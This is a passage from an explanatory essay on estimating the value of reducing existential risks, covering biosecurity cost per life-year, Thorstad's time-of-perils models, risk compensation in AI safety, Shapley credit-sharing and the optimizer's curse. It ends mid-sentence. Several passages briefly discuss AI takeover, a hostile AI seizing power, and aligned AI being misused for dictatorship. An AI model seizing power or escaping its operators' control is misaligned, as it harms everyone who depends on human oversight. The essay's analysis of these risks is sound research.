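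10^12 × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = 10^12 × (1 − r) ÷ r

(The sum should stop after 10,000 centuries, but this makes almost no difference if r is 1% or more.)

Work that removes 1% of the biological risk in every century lowers the total risk from r to r − 0.01b. The number of life-years it adds is:

10^12 × [(1 − r + 0.01b) ÷ (r − 0.01b) − (1 − r) ÷ r]

Since (1 − r) ÷ r equals 1 ÷ r − 1, this simplifies to:

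10^12 × [1 ÷ (r − 0.01b) − 1 ÷ r] = 10^12 × 0.01b ÷ [r × (r − 0.01b)]

If r = 0.2 and b = 0.02, the survey's figure for engineered pandemics, the work adds 10^12 × 0.0002 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1998), or about 5 billion life-years. The work costs $250 billion, or $50 per life-year, which is 400 times the original estimate of 12.5 cents.

This version is generous to biosecurity, because it assumes that the work lowers the risk in every future century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion pays for only one century of protection. If the work reduces only this century's risk, it adds:

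10^12 × 0.01b ÷ r

With the same inputs, this is 1 billion life-years, at $250 each.

The table gives the cost per life-year for all three estimates of biological risk:

| Source of the risk estimate | Original model | r = 20%, lasting cut | r = 20%, this century only | r = 1%, this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.13–$5 | $50–$2,000 | $250–$10,000 | $25–$500 |
| Pathogen research | $31–$1,600 | $12,500–$625,000 | $62,500–$3.1 million | $3,100–$156,000 |
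| Past attacks and wars | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $36,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |

(Some of the survey figures differ from Thorstad's. Thorstad's paper gives the lower survey risk as 0.005, but the original is 0.0005, so some of its costs are ten times too low. For r = 1%, the table also lowers the survey's 2% to 1%, because biological risk can't be larger than total risk.)

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. If total risk is 20% a century and the work affects only this century, biosecurity is less cost-effective than those charities on every estimate. If total risk is 1% a century, it is more cost-effective only near the top of the survey's range.

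If r is 1% and the cut is lasting, the revised model gives almost the same costs as the original. The original results are therefore consistent with background risk only if that risk is fairly low and one payment of $250 billion reduces biological risk forever.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also tried a version that gives less weight to later benefits, for policymakers who care mainly about the near future. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the survey estimate implies a cost of $770 to $30,000 per life-year, about three times as expensive as Thorstad's version for this century only. A 20% chance of catastrophe per century has the same effect as a discount rate of only about 0.2% a year.

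These corrections matter much less when someone is choosing between two existential risks. If work affects only this century, reducing biological risk by a basis point is worth as much as reducing AI risk by a basis point, because both protect the same expected future of 10^12 ÷ r life-years. (This treats catastrophes in the same century as mutually exclusive, which removes the small effect of the other risks described above.) That future is part of W, the value of averting a catastrophe, so it cancels as before unless one project's effects last longer. If r is small, a reduction that lasts two centuries is worth almost twice as much as one that lasts a single century.

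### Period risk and cumulative risk

*Period risk* is the chance of catastrophe in one period, such as a century. *Cumulative risk* is the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − period risk)^(number of periods)

With a risk of 20% per century, the cumulative risk over ten centuries is 89%.

Confusing cumulative risk with risk per century can make a huge achievement sound small. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a future of a billion years on Earth, containing 10^16 lives. He calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^16 × 10^−8 lives, or 100 million. Thorstad points out that this is true only of cumulative risk, the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be below about 2 in a million. Many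 people who work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times higher.

People today also have little control over most of the cumulative risk. They may be able to make this century safer and perhaps influence the next few, but it is hard to see how they could make people living a million years from now careful. But if the risk in later centuries is already tiny, cutting this century's risk by 10^−8 cuts the cumulative risk by nearly as much, and Bostrom's calculation is roughly right. So the disagreement is about how dangerous later centuries will be.

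### Why high risk can lower the value of reducing it

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) used a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show that a high r can weaken the case for reducing risk. In this model, every century has the same value and the same risk r, so the expected future is worth (1 − r) ÷ r centuries. That is 4 centuries if r is 20%, and 999 if r is 0.1%.

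Suppose some work removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later ones. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving is worth 1 ÷ r centuries, counting this one, so the work is worth:

f × r × (1 ÷ r) = f centuries

Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it entirely is worth only one century. When r is higher, the same fractional cut removes more risk, but there is less future to save, and these effects cancel exactly.

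Reducing risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when r is higher. Taking one percentage point off this century's risk is worth 0.05 centuries if r is 20%, and 0.5 centuries if r is 2%.

The value rises if later centuries are better than this one, perhaps because more people will be alive, but a high r then does even more damage. The table gives the value, in units of the present century, of removing 10% of this century's risk:

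| How the value of a century changes | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

Making the reduction permanent doesn't help much either if the risk stays high. If r is 20%, removing 10% of the risk in every century is worth about 0.6 centuries, and removing 90% is worth 45 centuries.

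All these results use the same r for this century and for later ones. Evidence that a pandemic is more likely *this* century, with no change in later risk, makes it more valuable to remove a fixed fraction of the risk, because that fraction is now more percentage points and the future that people would be saving is no smaller. Someone who raises r should therefore say which centuries have become more dangerous.

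### Could the risk fall and stay low?

Many people who think existential risk is high also think it is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If humanity survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, with a risk of r in each, and the risk then falls to a lasting low level, ℓ. In centuries, the value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk is:

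f × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × (1 − ℓ) ÷ ℓ

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and is always less than f. The second part is the cut in this century's risk, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. With r = 20% and f = 10%, Thorstad gets:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
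| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

Work to reduce existential risk is very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. In that case, it can be very valuable even when the current risk is high. Removing a fixed fraction of this century's risk is worth most when r, the risk per century during the dangerous period, is about 50% if that period lasts two centuries and about 10% if it lasts ten. In the ten-century case, the value falls at higher levels of risk because people will probably die out before the period ends.

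Thorstad doubts that such a fall is likely, and responds to three reasons people give for expecting one.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would happen or how much it would lower the risk. If nations became so united that each cared about everyone, a country with 5% of the world's population would care about 20 times as many people, which would make safety at most 20 times more important to its government. For China and India, which each have over 15%, the factor would be less than 7. This seems unlikely to lower the risk nearly enough to protect the future.

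Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of income on safety. In his model, risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this the best of the three arguments, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the largest risks seem to come from technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a country that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth may be able to deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others.

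The third argument is that people will settle other planets, so no single disaster could kill everyone. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, and total existential risk at 1 in 6. A hostile AI or a group spreading an engineered virus could probably reach Mars too. Settlements around distant stars would be better protected, but they probably won't exist for many millennia.

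Thorstad leaves aside a fourth argument, now central to the debate, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that AI has a non-trivial chance of making extinction almost impossible for billions of years, and that even a small chance of this makes avoiding a catastrophe very valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would last long enough to reach it after avoiding a given catastrophe. Avoiding that catastrophe is then worth 100 times less than if humanity were certain to reach safety, but its value is still enormous if the future could contain 10^30 people or more.

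Even a small chance of lasting safety matters a lot in the biosecurity model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that risk falls to almost nothing after this century, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. Surviving this century is then worth 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 105 centuries, instead of 5. With the survey's 2% risk from engineered pandemics, the cost per life-year falls from $250 to $12. With the estimates from pathogen research, it is still $3,000 to $150,000. A 1% chance of lasting safety can therefore make biosecurity more cost-effective than global health charities on the survey's higher risk estimate, but not on the lower estimates from pathogen research, unless the future is much larger than the model assumes.

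Uncertainty about r has a similar effect even if the true risk never changes. Suppose the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. The chance of catastrophe in the first century is 1 in 2. Surviving it is evidence that the risk is low, so the chance in the next century falls to 1 in 3, then 1 in 4, and so on. Over a million years, humanity survives for about 9 centuries on average, compared with 1 if people knew that the risk was 50%. The extra value comes from the possibility that the risk is very low, so its size depends on how much probability someone gives to values near zero.

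One commenter on the reply to Thorstad objected that the case for reducing existential risk used to need only dangerous technology and a large future population, but now also needs a technology that could remove nearly all other risks if people used it well. On this view, someone who doubts that such powerful AI is possible has no reason to accept the argument. Another commenter pointed out that large promised rewards are often so unlikely to arrive that their expected value is lower than that of smaller ones, and saw no reason to assume that this pattern stops when the rewards become astronomical.

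The reply also appeals to a tiny chance of infinite value. But as a third commenter noted, if a remote possibility gives one action infinite expected value, it gives every other action infinite expected value too, since the possibility remains open whichever action is taken. The argument then can't show that preventing extinction is better than buying malaria nets.

A finite version of the argument avoids this problem, but it still doesn't favour work on AI over work on pandemics just because AI might end the danger. People who survive a pandemic would also get the chance to build AI that makes them safe. But they would first have to survive the risk from AI, so reducing pandemic risk by a basis point is worth somewhat less, by the same modest factor as when both risks fall in one century.

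## What does the formula leave out when areas are compared?

The simple version of v = p × m leaves out other risks, which affect how much a given reduction is worth. It also leaves out several factors that change the size of the reduction itself. Most of these factors affect some areas much more than others, so they don't cancel when areas are compared.

### Work that raises the risk

Extra work can make a catastrophe more likely, so m can be negative. Suppose a grant would lower existential risk by 1 basis point if it went well, but has a 10% chance of doing an equal amount of harm. The expected reduction is:

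0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 basis points

If a project has a 90% chance of reducing a risk and a 10% chance of increasing it by the same amount, the expected reduction is a fifth less than if success were certain. If the harm were nine times as large as the benefit, the expected reduction would be zero. Rethink Priorities' scenarios allow for projects that backfire, but many simpler estimates don't. Leaving out this possibility favours areas where the work is closely tied to a dangerous technology.

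One worry about AI safety research is that it makes systems safe enough to release without making them safe. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This makes AI more reliable, so it may also make companies comfortable releasing more capable and dangerous models. Economists call this *risk compensation*. A well-known 1975 study found that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, though many studies in other areas have found little or no such effect.

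In the essay's model, other people do an amount S of safety work, and a developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C:

chance of survival = e^(−C ÷ S)

The developer maximises this chance times (C + k), where k is how much better life without AI would be than a catastrophe. The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. With k = 1, the results are:

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C can't exceed 1 |
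|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

Raising safety work from 2 to 4 makes catastrophe more likely if the developer is free to triple the system's capability. If something else already limits capability to 1, the same work cuts the risk from 39% to 22%. Aeroplanes seem to have followed the pattern in the last column. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once people were flying, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash.

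The effect therefore depends on how much developers are holding back because of the danger. A commenter on the essay saw little sign that they were holding back. If they aren't, nothing offsets the benefit of safety work. The author agreed about the present but thought there was a good chance that developers would hold back more in the future. The commenter also argued that much safety research helps developers agree on how large the risk is, which makes the most optimistic one less likely to go ahead when the others wouldn't.

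Competition can make risk compensation worse. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model, built by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which rival companies respond to a safety breakthrough by taking more risks, which can cancel its whole benefit. The breakthrough can even raise total risk, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms can keep racing forever only if the risk of disaster is low.

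Safety research could also make dangerous AI arrive sooner by making today's products more profitable and attracting investment. That would leave less time for other safety work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field will be doing 10,000 researcher-years of safety work a year when dangerous AI arrives. If it arrived a week earlier, the field would lose about 190 researcher-years. A project that contributed 100 researcher-years but caused that one-week speedup would reduce the total amount of safety work done in time.

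But companies already want their products to do what customers ask, so they would probably have developed most of these techniques soon anyway. Safety researchers are also a small share of the people advancing AI, and they may need to try the basic methods to find out where those methods fail. These replies are stronger for techniques that companies were about to develop than for ones they would have missed.

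Policy work can backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models companies that create general-purpose AI and "domain specialists" that adapt it for particular uses. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe. Suitable standards for both groups make the product safer and improve its performance.

A model can include these responses by multiplying m by the share of the benefit that remains after other people react. The share is 0.7 if developers offset 30% of a safety gain, and negative if they offset more than the whole gain.

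### Money that other people add or withdraw

If researchers solve a problem, the money that would have gone into it becomes available for something else. Cotton-Barratt added a term for this to the 2014 model of research without a deadline. For each year, multiply the chance that the solution arrives in that year by:

V ÷ (1 + i)^n

Here n is the number of years until then, i is the interest rate, and V is how useful a dollar is when other people spend it compared with when the donor does. Adding up all the years gives the value of the displaced resources. For a malaria vaccine, V might be 0.8, because the money would probably go to useful projects, but not quite the ones the donor would choose.

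If research spending grows at rate f, and there is a chance u of success by the time total spending rises from z to y, the sum is roughly:

u × V × f ÷ [i × ln(y ÷ z)]

In the fusion example, u is 0.5 and ln(y ÷ z) is 4.6. With V = 0.8 and both rates at 3%, the term is worth about 9 cents per dollar, compared with $22 from getting fusion sooner.

Cotton-Barratt thought the term would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two for problems that could be worth working on. A dollar spent now can't free up more than a dollar later, so if its other benefits are worth at least a dollar, the term can at most double the total. Leaving it out makes problems that people expect to solve soon look slightly less valuable to work on.

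The factor of two doesn't cover funders who change their plans before anyone finds a solution. Cotton-Barratt assumed they wouldn't, but expected this to be only roughly true. In the very short term, a grant probably has no effect on other funders. Over a few years, it might show them that the area is promising and attract more money. In the long run, they might give less because the best opportunities are gone.

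*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example of each effect. Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on nets, and this leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. The $1 million is then worth 1 + 0.4 − 0.2 = $1.2 million of nets. Suppose instead that the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets, but spends it on something half as valuable because the Against Malaria Foundation has already bought them. The $1 million is then worth 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = $0.75 million of nets.

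Including these effects in m requires estimates of how much money moves and how much good it does in its other use. If a grant for pandemics leads another funder to switch to AI safety, and a dollar does equal good in both areas, no value is lost. Ignoring other funders' responses overrates areas where a large funder would have filled the gap anyway and underrates young fields where early work attracts new money. Cotton-Barratt's second model of AI timing includes this last effect in an extreme form.

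### Several groups claiming the same reduction

Suppose a treaty would remove 10 basis points of risk, but only if a research institute, a campaign group and a team of negotiators each spend $100 million on it. Each can truthfully say that its $100 million made a difference of 10 basis points, at a cost of $10 million per basis point. Their claims add up to 30 basis points, but together they spent $300 million to remove 10, or $30 million per basis point.

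The *Shapley value* is a rule for sharing credit so that the shares add up to the total. Each participant's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every order in which the participants could have joined. In the treaty example, whoever joins last adds all 10 basis points. Each group is last in a third of the orders, so each gets credit for 3.3 basis points, at $30 million each.

Counterfactual claims can also add up to less than the total value produced. Sempere points out that Newton and Leibniz each made no difference to whether calculus was invented, since the other would have invented it anyway. The Shapley value gives each half the credit. Logarithmic returns have the same effect on the total, because one more person adds less than the average person's share.

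If everyone reports their counterfactual effect, areas where many groups depend on each other will look more cost-effective than areas where each group works alone. Shapley values correct this, but they depend on how the groups are counted. In Sempere's example, an Indian state spends $60 million vaccinating 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise the figure to 35%. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's cost per vaccination rises to $2.20.

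Sempere argues that people should maximise their Shapley value because maximising their own counterfactual effect can leave everyone worse off. Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. Together they could fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each could fund a separate project worth 10. If each assumes that the other will give to the joint project, each concludes that joining adds 15 units and funding a separate project adds only 10, so they end up with 15 units instead of 20. Each person's Shapley value for the joint project is only 7.5, so if they maximise Shapley value they choose the separate projects.

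This is a good argument when Alice and Bob can still coordinate. If Bob has already paid for half of the joint project and can't get his money back, Alice should pay for the other half, because that adds 15 units. A Shapley calculation gives the right answer here only if it treats Bob's payment as fixed. A donor who can't influence other funders should therefore use m without adjusting it, while funders who plan together should compare whole plans.

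### Partial success

Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty assumes that a problem is either fully solved or not solved at all. But a safety method might work on most AI systems and fail on a few, and a better network for detecting new diseases could stop some pandemics but not others.

For example, suppose a problem would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arose. A project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing this risk completely and a separate 1 in 100 chance of removing a fifth of it. The first possibility lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 × 20% = 0.02 percentage points, and the second by 0.01 × 4% = 0.04 percentage points. Someone who counts only a complete solution misses two-thirds of the benefit.

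The formula can account for steady progress if m means the fall in the chance of catastrophe, given that humanity faces the problem, and the modeller adds up every way of reducing that chance. Models with a single threshold for success favour problems that need one breakthrough over those where people can make steady progress.

### Disasters that fall short of extinction

The formula counts only existential catastrophes, so it gives no value to preventing a war that kills 30% of people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only extinction prevents all future generations from existing.

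Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, show that this argument assumes the survivors' population eventually recovers. They measure a catastrophe by its *long-term value ratio*:

ratio = percentage of present and future lives lost ÷ percentage of current lives lost

Extinction has a ratio of 100 ÷ 100 = 1. A smaller catastrophe from which the population recovers has a ratio below 1. Suppose governments have already divided their money so that the last dollar saves the same number of current lives whichever catastrophe it targets. A donor who cares about all generations should then target the catastrophe with the highest ratio.

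Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. Alexandrie and Eden consider three models:

- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more resources each, so they have more children until the population recovers.
- If social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. A catastrophe that kills half the population leaves it 50% smaller for as long as those norms last.
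- In the Barro–Becker model, which economists often use to study modern fertility, survivors earn higher wages. They can afford more children, but taking time off work to raise them costs more. With standard inputs, the population partly recovers if fewer than about 13% of people die, but the loss grows over time if more die.

*Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, an online summary of the version published in 2025, puts the highest ratio in the Barro–Becker model at just under 2.4, for a catastrophe that kills about 35% of people.

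Nuclear war could have a different long-run effect from a pandemic because it destroys factories and cities as well as killing people. If a war kills half the population and destroys half the capital, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages don't change, so in the Barro–Becker model people have the same number of children and the population stays 50% smaller. A pandemic leaves the capital intact, so its long-run effect could be proportionally larger or smaller than the death toll.

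This can change which area comes first. Suppose a grant for pandemics removes 1 basis point of extinction risk and 10 basis points of the risk of a pandemic that kills 10% of people. A grant for nuclear war removes only 0.1 basis points of extinction risk, but also 10 basis points of the risk of a war that destroys 30% of both population and capital. (These numbers are invented.) The table gives the total value of each grant, measured in basis points of extinction risk:

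| What happens after a smaller catastrophe | Pandemic grant | Nuclear grant |
|---|---|---|
| Population soon recovers (Malthusian) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Social norms determine family size | 2 | 3.1 |
| Barro–Becker | Between 1 and 2 | 3.1 |

The pandemic grant is ten times better if the population recovers, but the nuclear grant is better in the other two models. If the pandemic killed 35% of people instead of 10%, the pandemic grant would be worth about 9 basis points in the Barro–Becker model, more than the nuclear grant. If the war also permanently destroyed 30% of the world's natural resources, Alexandrie notes that even the Malthusian model would no longer predict a recovery.

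The challenge to the recovery assumption is useful, but the results are weak evidence for any particular ranking because they depend on fertility patterns lasting for a very long time. Alexandrie and Eden suggest that evolution could favour people who want more children, or that growth driven by AI could run into limits on energy or land, and either could bring back Malthusian conditions. Chevalier's figures suggest that the United States spends far too little on asteroids even by its own standards. Governments therefore don't seem to divide their money as the ratio requires, so a comparison still needs separate estimates of m.

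Alexandrie and Eden also show how much assuming a permanent effect can raise an estimate. Saving a person with malaria nets costs about $5,000, and supplying that person with an average share of the world's capital would cost about $40,000 more. If doing both permanently enlarges the population, and the future would otherwise contain 10^24 lives, then $100 spent this way adds 275 billion future lives, about 1,000 times as many as a published estimate for biosecurity. They warn against taking the figure literally, and I think it is a better reason to doubt that the effect is permanent than to fund the nets and capital.

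People who count only those alive today don't need to settle any of this. By their count, the pandemic grant saves 1.6 million lives in expectation and the nuclear grant about 2.5 million, the same ratio as in the social norms model. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports doing more to prevent catastrophes. In such an analysis, most of the benefit can come from preventing disasters that leave survivors.

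### Work that affects several risks

Some work reduces many risks at once, so it has no single p. Its value is the sum over all of them:

v = p(1) × m(1) + p(2) × m(2) + p(3) × m(3) + …

For example, a grant that helps governments make better decisions in emergencies might have these effects:

| Problem | p | m (in millionths) | p × m (in millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
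| Engineered pandemic | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.5 |

Someone who assessed this grant only as work on AI would miss more than half of its value. Counting one risk at a time therefore undervalues broad work relative to specialised work.

Work on one risk can also increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods of aligning AI, which make it do what its designers or users want, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that obeys its operators is less likely to seize power for itself, but they could use it to set up a dictatorship, which they couldn't rely on a disobedient AI to do.

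If alignment research lowers the risk of an AI takeover by 3 in a million and raises the risk from misuse by 1 in a million, it lowers the total risk by 2 in a million. If it raised the risk from misuse by more than 3 in a million, it would do more harm than good. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't estimate the sizes of these effects, so their argument shows that the effect on misuse belongs in the calculation, but not that the total is negative. They think some approaches could avoid the tradeoff, and recommend making AI systems more robust, developing ways to control them, and especially good governance.

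### Where one area ends and another begins

The same research can look more or less valuable depending on whether its area is defined as "AI takeover" or "catastrophes caused by AI". A wider area usually has a higher p, because it includes more ways for things to go wrong, but it also has more people already working on it.

It is often unclear how much money a narrow area receives. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* points out that a dollar spent preparing for pandemics lowers the chance of mild, catastrophic and extinction-level outbreaks at once. Nobody can therefore say how much of that dollar went to preventing extinction.

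Suppose the risk of extinction from all pandemics is 1%, of which 0.95 percentage points come from engineered ones. The world will spend $10 billion on pandemics in total, including $500 million specifically on engineered ones. An estimator assumes that each 1% increase in an area's spending removes 0.1% of its risk. A $10 million grant for work on engineered pandemics then has two possible values:

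All pandemics: 0.1% more spending removes 0.01% of a 1% risk, or 1 in a million

Engineered pandemics: 2% more spending removes 0.2% of a 0.95% risk, or 19 in a million

Each calculation uses the same area for both the risk and the spending, but the results differ by a factor of 19. In the first, the estimator assumes that general spending helps against engineered pandemics as much as specialised spending does, and in the second that it doesn't help at all. If each general dollar is half as useful against engineered pandemics as a specialised one, the relevant total is $5.25 billion and the grant is worth 1.8 in a million.

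When a narrowly defined area is compared with a broad one, the narrow one will usually look more neglected than it is. An estimator can reduce this error by weighting spending by how much it helps with the specific problem, which makes the choice of boundary matter less. Another option is to keep the wider area and give the specialised project a leverage ratio above 1.

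## How much weight should such an estimate carry in a decision?

Several of the problems described can change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. A funder who has allowed for all of them still has to decide what to do when the result differs from expert opinion or from their own judgement.

### The case for models

Cotton-Barratt argued that explicit models deserve more weight in comparisons between whole areas than they do elsewhere, "because the alternatives are worse than usual". People get little feedback on their intuitions about such comparisons, and intuition is poor at judging differences in scale. Cutting existential risk by 1 in 100,000 feels much like cutting it by 1 in a million, but it is worth ten times as much, and an explicit model accounts for that difference.

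In the 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt hesitated to take the output of even his own models at face value. He added that simple models often leave out important factors that people consider intuitively, and that nobody should trust a single model completely.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A funder who picks the area with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. An area can rank first because work on it is valuable or because someone overestimated that value, so the highest estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

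Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. With 30 options, it will average about 2.

The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option then often has the highest estimate. If the true values of the three options are 1 apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

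The optimizer's curse also favours the options with the weakest evidence. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a donor choosing among 15 well-studied charities and 15 speculative ones. The true number of lives saved had the same average and spread in both groups, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative group. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. The donor would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative group.

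### Correcting a noisy estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which is what someone would believe about an option before seeing the estimate:

corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × centre of the prior

w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the options' true values, and e is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. Cost-effectiveness can vary by several orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to do the calculation with logarithms.

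Suppose a typical project has a value of 1, and true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. About two-thirds of projects then lie between 0.3 and 3. Someone estimates that work in a new area is worth 1,000, with an error of 1 on the same scale, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the error is less than a factor of ten. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, which gives:

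w = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2

corrected logarithm = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6

corrected median = 10^0.6 = about 4

The estimate falls from 1,000 to 4 because the original figure is much more likely to come from a large error than from an extraordinary project. A true value of 1,000 would be six standard deviations above a typical project, whereas an error of that size would be only three standard deviations.

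A funder maximising expected value should use the mean, which is about 7, because the remaining uncertainty is skewed upwards. The mean for a project nobody has evaluated is 1.9 for the same reason, so the new area is about 3.5 times as good in expectation.

The table shows how the corrected median for an estimate of 1,000 depends on the two standard deviations:

| Spread of true values (s) | Error of 0.25 | Error of 0.5 | Error of 1 | Error of 2 |
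|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 32 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 670 | 250 | 32 | 4 |
| 2 | 900 | 670 | 250 | 32 |

The correction reduces estimates for speculative areas the most because their errors are largest. With a spread of 0.5, a well-studied project with an estimate of 10 and an error of 0.25 has a corrected median of 6.3. That is higher than the new area's 4, even though the project's original estimate was 100 times lower.

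But large errors alone don't justify a large discount. As titotal points out, the discount depends only on the ratio of e to s, so speculative projects with errors twice as large deserve the same discount if their true value also varies twice as much. The correction also doesn't change the order of two options that have the same prior and equally large errors. It is therefore more likely to change a comparison between AI safety and malaria nets than one between AI safety and engineered pandemics, where both estimates rely heavily on guesswork.

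### How large should the discount be?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, used the same kind of correction in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples was a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more, but someone who always picks the highest estimate would have to choose the new one.

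Karnofsky mainly criticized people who make a rough estimate, cut it by some cautious-sounding percentage and then treat the result as reliable. In the example above, cutting 1,000 by 99% would still leave 10, which is more than the corrected median or mean.

He also considered estimates so rough that the error is as large as the estimate itself. Using an ordinary scale, with a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of X with an error of X has a corrected value of:

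X ÷ (X² + 1)

Under these assumptions, an estimate of 10 is worth about 0.1 and an estimate of 1,000 about 0.001, so a larger estimate with no better evidence is worth less.

But nobody knows the right prior. Karnofsky acknowledged that a charity could be compared with similar charities, all charities or everything people do to help others, and that he couldn't usefully state his own prior as a formula. He preferred to rely on intuition and let other people challenge it.

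In the comments on the GiveWell essay, David Barry showed how much this choice matters. He took an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for $100, and assumed that this was among the best 5% of results. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by only a factor of 10, the figure is about $260.

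Toby Ord agreed in the same comments that estimates need correcting, but thought a bell curve was sometimes the wrong shape, even on a logarithmic scale. If very good options are more common than a bell curve implies, the correction can be much smaller. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the new area belongs to a class whose true values have a spread of 1 instead of 0.5. An estimate of 1,000 is evidence for this and raises the chance to 25%. The area's expected value then rises from about 7 to about 35.

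With enough estimates, a funder can try to work out the spread of true values from the estimates themselves, using a *hierarchical* model. Smith and Winkler used such models, as did a paper that reached a similar analysis a year later, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026). But the funder needs to know how large the errors are. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.1 and the errors have one of 1, the true spread is √(1.21 − 1) = 0.46, and an estimate of 1,000 is corrected to about 3. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, the true spread is 0.75, and the same estimate is corrected to about 26.

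Someone who doubts the prior has good reason to try several, but should still correct the estimate. Taking an estimate of 1,000 literally amounts to assuming that a project is as likely to be worth 1,000 or a million as 1. That assumption is also a prior, and a much less plausible one.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the chance of a catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. The full probability is:

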